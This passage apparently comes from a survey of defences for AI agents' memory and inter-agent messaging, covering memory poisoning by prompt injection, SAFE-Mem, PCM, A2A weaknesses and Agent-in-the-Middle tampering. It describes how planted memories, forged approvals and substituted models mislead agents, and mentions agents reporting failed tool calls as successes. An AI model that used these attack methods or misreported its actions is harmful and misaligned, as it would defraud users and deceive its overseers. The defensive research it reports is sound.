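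The request is a prompt injection. If it works, the memory it leaves looks like the user's own preference, and a later recommendation that follows it would seem to serve the user well. If the assistant had also stored that "prefers this lender" came from a button on the lender's website, it would have a reason to ignore the note.

Microsoft counted attempts to poison assistants' memory, but not how many succeeded. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several reported problems in its own Copilot. The report's example of a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a planted recommendation is hypothetical. So the report is good evidence that people attempt memory poisoning for profit, but it doesn't show that anybody lost money.

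### Storing the type of each claim

One remedy is to store every claim with its origin and conditions, in fields that a summary can't silently drop. *Stored Is Not Supported* works this out for claims about an agent, its user and their dealings with others. Each claim *v* has four properties:

λ(*v*) = (*τ*, *φ*, *T*, *S*)

Here *φ* is the claim, *T* is the period in which it is valid, and *S* lists who may use it and for what. The "epistemic role" *τ* records the kind of claim, such as an event the agent observed, a report from an authenticated person, an interpretation, or unverified text from a search. The system also links each claim to the ones it came from. Summarising creates a new claim and leaves the old one in place. A claim that depends on unverified text cannot take the role of an observed event or an authenticated report.

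Before the agent makes a statement, a program looks for a matching claim and returns "supported", "unknown" or "unavailable". It can also flag claims that conflict, have expired or are off limits to the person asking. If the agent had stored the refund rule as a permission with its end date, the program would return "unknown" with an expired flag for a query in August, and would block an unqualified statement that the permission still holds.

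The paper tests the design on 24 hand-written cases. The agent's draft statement was unsafe to release as it stood in 19 of them and properly supported in the other five. The program released all five supported statements, and it released none of the 19 unsafe ones without a qualification. A simpler rule that checked only source tags released 18 of the 19 unsafe statements, because a tag doesn't record whether a claim has expired or whether two reports share one origin.

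These results confirm little more than that the program follows its own rules. The tests used no language model or search, and each claim came with its role, dates and scope already filled in. A working agent has to extract those details from ordinary sentences, which is the step where the agent in the refund example lost the end date.

### Authority labels in SAFE-Mem

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, built a system for text that language models have to interpret, and tested it with four models. It orders claims by how much they bind the agent:

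description < attribute < preference < rule < permission

A description only reports what a source asserted, while a permission changes what the agent may do. Each claim *c* has a kind *κ*, which is its place in this order, and an authority *α*, which is the strongest kind its source may establish. The user's own words can establish a permission. A document or web page can establish only a description. The claim then counts as the lower of the two:

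*λ*(*c*) = min(*κ*(*c*), *α*(*c*))

A third label, the scope, records whose affairs the claim has authority over. Before searching the memory, the system determines what level and scope of claim the request requires, then excludes everything below that level or outside that scope. A web page's statement that the user prefers a certain lender can therefore be used to answer "What did that page claim?" but not "Which lender should I use?"

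Software sets a sentence's authority by the channel it arrived through, so persuasive wording can't raise it. A claim that the agent derives from several sources gets the authority of the weakest one, so summarizing material can't raise its authority either. Unlike the information-flow labels described earlier, which usually mark text as trusted or untrusted for every purpose, these authority labels let the agent use the same memory for one request and not for another.

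Li and colleagues compared this with a defence that withholds everything derived from outside material. The ranges cover the four models:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Requests to remember something that the agent later honoured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9–49.8% | 71.5–79.5% |
| Withhold all outside material | 0.5–2.7% | 2.0–9.6% |
| SAFE-Mem | 1.5–6.2% | 83.1–86.3% |

Blocking by source alone stopped slightly more attacks on most models but made the memory nearly useless, because much of what people ask an agent to remember arrives with a document. SAFE-Mem still stored the harmful claim in 38.0% of attacks on one model and 57.6% on another, but retrieved it for the later request in only 1.1% and 2.8%.

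SAFE-Mem also stopped a version of the MINJA attack, in which one user of a shared medical memory plants records that lead other users' queries to the wrong patient. The agent still wrote code for the wrong patient in 72.4% of cases, but the software blocked it from running because the patient's identifier came only from another user's memories. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped the attack, but it removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem.

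Its results were weaker when a document only suggested something about the user. In about half of those cases, the agent still stated the suggestion as fact. Li and colleagues also exclude false facts that don't claim anyone's authority, so an agent can still use a wrong price on a web page as a report of what appears on that page.

In the refund example, the company's genuine policy page counts as a document by default, so it can establish only a description, just as an impostor's page can. It can authorise refunds only if somebody with authority explicitly asks the agent to keep it as a rule or permission. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a person may be persuaded to endorse something false. If that happens, the false entry is stored with a label that gives it full authority.

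### Deleting a false memory

Once the company discovers that "Standard refund limit: $500" is wrong, it can delete the note. But the agent may already have used that note to write a reply template, a summary of the refund process and a note about what customers can expect, all of which remain after the deletion.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing memory systems by deleting, correcting or replacing a source. Afterwards, 70 to 94% of the items derived from that source were still available to the agent, and at least 92% of later actions used invalid information. None of the six systems was designed to withdraw derived items, so the result reflects a missing feature more than a malfunction.

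Their own system first withdraws everything that it can trace to the faulty source. It then decides which items to rebuild from the sources that remain valid, by maximising

Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ − *λ* Σ *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if the system rebuilds item *i* and 0 if it doesn't, *w*ᵢ is the item's value, *c*ᵢ is the cost of rebuilding it, and *λ* here sets how much cost matters. The system can't rebuild an item unless it also rebuilds the affected items that it depends on.

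No invalid item stayed available, which the design guarantees if the record of where each item came from is complete. The system restored only 5.1% to 45.1% of the items it considered for rebuilding, depending on the test. Trying to rebuild everything restored slightly more but cost more.

Withdrawing every conclusion that relied on a false source also removes those that have other support. Suppose the agent noted that order 4471 deserves a refund, citing both the false limit and a photograph of a broken lamp. The photograph still supports the refund even though the limit is wrong. The method in *Stored Is Not Supported* keeps a claim if at least one complete set of its sources contains nothing the company has revoked.

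*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a looser version of this rule. Its method traces what depends on a faulty memory, keeps whatever has another admissible source, and repeats only the steps needed for a correct answer. In 150 constructed cases, it kept every true memory and produced the right answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model directed the repair. But the original error returned in later use in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the model-directed repair.

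One weakness is that the method keeps a whole conclusion if even one of its sources remains. It would keep a travel plan that sets a destination and a budget if one good source supports the destination, even if the budget came from the false memory. The method also needs somebody to identify the faulty memory first, and it can't reverse effects outside the agent, such as a refund the customer has already received.

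### Which view copes best with memory

Limits on a stored memory's influence have the best test results here. SAFE-Mem sharply reduced attacks while keeping most of the memory, and the compaction study shows why software outside the model should carry the labels. These limits still depend on someone approving the right policy, and they do nothing about an expired rule unless its label includes the end date.

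Recording where information came from matters more for memory than for a single decision, because both repair methods depend on knowing which notes came from which source. In June, Microsoft (2026) published design principles that call for having this information before an agent stores anything, and for fresh checks on age and tampering when it retrieves something. Microsoft's own Copilot logs each change to a memory, but tracing a memory from its source to its later effects is still a goal.

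Authentication is much less useful once the agent paraphrases what was signed. The manager's signature on the May rule doesn't cover the agent's note about it. If the agent's software signs the note, that signature shows only who wrote the note. The manager's signature is still useful if the note links to the signed original and the agent reopens it.

The fourth view has mixed support. Han gave agents a harmful tool, which they failed to refuse in 90.6% of runs. A label requiring them to inspect the tool's code before using it reduced the failure rate to 9.4%. Adding a stored memory that the user had approved the tool raised the rate to 61.7%, and putting a note before that memory to mark the history as unverified lowered it to 4.4%. Of the three models, one mostly followed the label, while the other two gave more weight to the memory.

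An agent can therefore doubt its memories when something prompts it to, but doubting a memory won't recover a lost end date. For a refund limit, the agent could store the address of the policy page and re-read the page before each payment. It can't do this for a customer's preference or last month's conversation, where the memory may be the only record.

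## Whether a message from another agent can be believed

When one agent hands part of a job to another, the receiver may have only the sender's message to rely on. Suppose the company splits refunds between a support agent, which talks to customers, and a payments agent, which has permission to send money. The payments agent receives this message: "Refund $350 on order 4471. A manager has approved this."

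An outsider may have sent the message while posing as the support agent. Someone may have intercepted a genuine message and changed $35 to $350. Or the support agent may have sent this exact message even though no manager approved anything. A signature can reveal the impostor and the altered amount, but not the false claim of approval, because the support agent would sign that message too.

The four views differ on whether authenticating the sender is enough. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, points out that an agent can send false reports without being hostile. Text planted in a customer's email may steer it, or it may report a failed tool call as a success. Authentication may therefore not be enough even when a company runs both agents and has no reason to expect its own support agent to lie.

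### What A2A authenticates

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different organisations find each other and delegate tasks. Google introduced it in April 2025 and passed it to the Linux Foundation that June. The client agent, which delegates the task, can't see the other agent's reasoning or tools. It learns about that agent from an *Agent Card*, a file listing the agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements.

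A2A's 2025 specification required servers to authenticate every incoming request. According to *A2A Protocol* (2026), a web guide that quotes version 1.0, this rule still applies. The table shows how far the protection extends:

| Question | Protection in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Who is making the request? | The server must authenticate every request |
| Which server has the client reached? | The client should check the server's certificate, and a signature on the Agent Card is optional |
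| Did anyone change the message on the way? | Production systems must use an encrypted connection, which protects one connection at a time |
| Does the other agent have the skills it lists? | None |
| Did the reported event happen? | None |

Signing a card doesn't help unless the client checks the signature. In AG2, a toolkit for building agents, signing and checking are separate settings, and a developer has to turn on each one, according to its *Card Signing* documentation. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation explains that the client fetches the public key from an address given with the signature, so it also needs a separate reason to trust the key's publisher.

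In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses that would remain even if everyone followed the protocol's rules and used every optional safeguard. They used a language model to help turn 929 statements from the specification into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions. They then searched the map for sequences of permitted steps that break one of the protocol's security goals, and found eleven weaknesses.

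One weakness concerns delegation. A2A authenticates each connection separately, so if the support agent's request passes through an intermediary, the payments agent can verify only the intermediary. Another weakness lets an agent advertise skills it doesn't have, receive confidential data and return invented results without causing an error. These findings come from the specification's text, not from attacks on working systems, and experts confirmed 73.3% of what the method flagged. Lotfi and colleagues reported the two most severe weaknesses to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on changes.

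A2A lets an agent pause a task until somebody authorises the next step. However, AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) quotes the current A2A draft as leaving open what form the authorisation takes, what it covers, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it. The payments agent therefore has no standard form of approval to check when another agent tells it "a manager has approved this".

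### Altered messages between agents

Agents that work together inside one system often have less protection than A2A offers. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) notes that these agents often do not rigorously check who sent a message or whether it was changed. According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents often recognise each other by role descriptions and the course of the conversation, both of which an impostor can imitate.

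*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) shows that an attacker can disrupt a whole group of agents by intercepting and changing one agent's messages, without modifying the agents themselves. The paper calls this attack *Agent-in-the-Middle*. For simplicity, the study leaves out tools and outside databases.

*To trust or not to trust* (2025), a paper on managing trust between agents, repeats the attack to try to make the group refuse its tasks, and measures success by the share of requests refused. A group that refuses a valid refund has failed the customer, but it hasn't paid money on false information. In a more relevant attack from the same paper, a language model rewrites one agent's messages to add false information. The paper measures this attack's success by how often the group gets the task wrong, which also counts mistakes the group would have made without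 any attack.

Signing would expose an interceptor's changes, but not false information that the sender itself had signed.

### How PCM checks a refund request

Ghosh's *Proof-Carrying Messages* (PCM) has the sender attach evidence to what it reports. In the paper's example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. Agent A reports that Alice approved refunds up to $200 for this order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from a certain server.

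The evidence comes from a *signer*, a separate service that agent A can't control. Agent A sends each tool call to the signer, which decides whether to allow it and records it in a log that agents can't edit. The signer holds all the keys, so agent A can't sign anything itself. When agent A sends a message, it attaches the relevant records, and agent B checks them without contacting the signer.

Agent B also needs proof that the records are in the log. The signer hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which it signs. To show that a record contributed to this final hash, agent A needs to supply only the hashes used to combine with the record's hash at each step. For a log of *n* records, that is at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, or 20 for a million records.

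Agent B then gives each claim one of three results. A claim is *proven* if a record written by someone other than agent A supports it, and *unproven* if the evidence is missing or is only agent A's own report. It is *failed* if the evidence is invalid or contradicts it. In the example, the checks work as follows:

- For the approval, agent B looks for three linked records: Alice's answer, the request she answered, and the action that the request concerned. An early draft of PCM needed only the answer, but agents choose the names of their own actions, so an agent could give a harmless action a misleading name and get that approved.
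- For the tests, a separate program must have run exactly the stated command and recorded a success. Agent B should also compare the command with those it accepts, because a command can succeed without running the tests that matter.
- For the fetched order, there must be a record of a completed connection to the server. An attempt to connect isn't enough.

Alice's approval also takes the form of a *grant*, a signed permission with limits. If she allows agent A to pass it on, each new grant must be at least as narrow as the one before:

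request ∈ Sat(*C*ₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ Sat(*C*₀)

*C*₀ is the set of conditions that Alice approved, *C*ₙ is the set of conditions in the last grant, and Sat is the set of requests that meet a given set of conditions. Agent A could pass on permission for $150, but not for $250. Rajagopalan and Rao's permissions shrink in a similar way, but a PCM grant must begin with a recorded approval by a person.

Ghosh's demonstration shows how small changes to the message affect the outcome:

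| Agent A's action | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Requests $120 with proof of Alice's approval | Agent B accepts |
| Adds that the tests passed, without evidence | Agent B accepts, but marks the claim about the tests as unproven |
| Changes the hash of one record | Agent B rejects the message |
| Requests $500 with the same approval | Agent B rejects the message |
| Asks the signer to sign as agent B | The signer refuses |

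PCM could stop the $350 refund if the payments agent requires a grant for every refund and the manager's grant stops at $200. The payments agent would then reject the request whatever the support agent has read. PCM wouldn't detect the false policy page, though, because "the refund limit is $500" isn't one of the four types of claim it covers: a person approved something, a test passed, an agent reached a server, or an agent wrote a file.

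### Tests of PCM

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages based on real test runs, web requests, file changes and approvals. Of these, 712 contained a lie, such as an invented approval, a forged record or an expired grant. Ghosh compared PCM with models of other protocols, built from their specifications:

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond plain A2A | 712 |
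| A signed Agent Card | 712 |
| The sender's signature on each request, with protection against replays | 682 |
| Receipts showing that records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Signed authorisations for payments | 504 |
| The last three together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

The comparison supports the claim that knowing the sender isn't enough, but it doesn't measure how often real agents believe lies. The receivers were programs that applied fixed checks, and the one for plain A2A accepted everything by design. A language model might have doubted some of the messages. Ghosh wrote both the protocol and the lies. In the first run, the receiver for Ghosh's protocol accepted 23 of 687 lies, and Ghosh fixed the faults responsible for 13 of them before running the enlarged test again.

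PCM rejected 626 lies and marked another 76 as unproven. Those 76 could still do harm, depending on how the receiver treats the label. Liao and colleagues found that models only partly respect such labels, so ordinary software should decide which actions require proof.

The ten lies that PCM accepted were all claims that had once been true. In five, the tests had passed but failed after someone changed the code. In the other five, the agent had written a file and later overwritten it. The records were genuine, but they showed only that an event had happened, not that its result still held. Ghosh recommends that receivers reject old evidence and plans a version in which the sender must include every record since the event.

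PCM proved 76 of 78 honest claims that had proper evidence (97%), just short of Ghosh's target of 99%. In the other two cases, the agent had reached servers that answered "not found", but the log recorded the requests as failures. Checking takes only about a millisecond per message.

### If the signer is compromised

The security proofs assume that the signer is honest, that the programs running the tools report accurately, and that the people giving approvals are who they seem to be. They also assume that clocks roughly agree and that the receiver remembers which messages it has already accepted.

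Anyone who obtains the signer's key can send messages as any agent in that log, invent approvals by any person, and sign a log of events that never happened. Independent *witnesses* can limit the damage by also signing the log's state, which they do only if it is consistent with what they saw before. But they don't sign messages or grants, so a thief could still forge Alice's permission for a refund.

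A receiver that learns of the leak can stop trusting the key, but this also invalidates honest messages signed with it. The receiver then has to treat everything it has accepted since the leak as unverified. PCM therefore moves trust from many agents to one service. This is worthwhile if the company can protect that service better than it can protect its agents, for example by running it on a separate machine that never processes customers' emails.

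### A correct answer to an unverifiable input

False information can also pass through several agents that each do their work correctly. Suppose a policy agent looks up the refund limit and reports it to a support agent, which then tells a payments agent what to pay. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) proposes checking such chains by *replay*, in which an auditor reruns an agent's declared model on the recorded input and compares the new output with the original. If they differ too much, the agent may have used another model.

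Zhou proves that one agent whose work nobody can replay breaks this check for every agent after it. Call that agent *v*ₖ, and suppose it produced *o*′ instead of the output *o*\* that its declared model would have produced. The next agent receives *o*′, and replay confirms that

*v*ₖ₊₁(*o*′) = *o*ₖ₊₁

Replay shows that the next agent processed *o*′ faithfully, but not whether *o*′ was right. Even if nobody can check how the policy agent arrived at the $500 it reported, replay can confirm that the support agent correctly turned "$500" into "pay $350".

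The theorem is about computation, and the problem is worse for knowledge. Replay can't detect a false input that was recorded accurately. If somebody had altered the policy page, the policy agent's own work would also pass, because its model would again read $500 on the recorded page.

Replay is also difficult in practice, because the same model can answer differently each time. Zhou ran nine models repeatedly at minimum randomness and scored how closely each model's answers matched, with 1 meaning identical. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.987, but Kimi K2.5 averaged only 0.169. For agents that write prose, Zhou suggests a passing score of 0.10. Answers from different models averaged 0.114 across all tasks, so a substituted model could easily pass.

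If an agent in the middle of a chain isn't reproducible, Zhou recommends a checkpoint, such as human review or secure hardware that attests to what ran. For the refund limit, human review would be more useful, since hardware would only confirm that the policy agent had run as declared.

### Checking a case across organisations

When agents belong to different organisations, an investigator may not have access to all their systems. *A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a program that works from a saved bundle of evidence instead. In the paper's example, a doctor opens a case, one agent orders a laboratory test, a second returns the result, and a third submits an insurance claim.

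The program represents each event as a point in a graph and links two events when one is required evidence for the other. It hashes the events and links, then combines those hashes into a single hash for the case. An investigator can later recompute this hash and compare it with a trusted copy made when the organisations saved the evidence. The program also checks that all required events are present, belong to the same case and occurred in the right order.

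Hashes alone wouldn't be enough, because they would all match even if the laboratory result was already missing when the organisations saved the bundle. The program would still reject the insurance claim in that case, because nothing supports it. The program accepted one complete bundle and rejected 13 that Alshammari and Bahsi had altered, each for the expected reason. It also accepted a valid bundle made with A2A's official software kit.

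All the evidence was synthetic and followed one healthcare procedure, so the test shows that the checks work as written, but not that they would work in real disputes. The program relies on honest records of the events and doesn't check whether an agent's output was correct. If the laboratory agent returned another patient's values under the right case number, the bundle could still pass.

### What could convince the payments agent

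The payments agent needs to authenticate the sender, because otherwise anyone could request a refund. But knowing who sent the request doesn't establish that the manager approved it. *The Crowd in the Machine* describes a 2026 incident in which some agents used cryptographic signing to check whom they were dealing with, but the group still shared a false belief about how its work would be judged. Authentication is more useful when the approval is signed by someone other than the agent that benefits from it, as in PCM.

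Input records usually help only after the event, but PCM lets the receiver check them before it pays. Records still can't make a false statement true, and *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the same limit for blockchains.

Limiting what a message can influence is the best protection for the payment itself. A payments agent that needs a valid grant doesn't have to decide whether the support agent is honest, because no message can raise the limit. These limits work less well for facts that nobody can approve in advance, such as whether the customer's lamp arrived broken.

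The payments agent can't learn much by studying the message, because a true report and a false one may use the same words. It has to check the event itself, for example by asking the manager directly. Asking a third agent helps only if that agent didn't get its information from the support agent. A direct check, where possible, can catch errors that a signed record misses. Running the tests again would have exposed the five outdated test results that PCM accepted.
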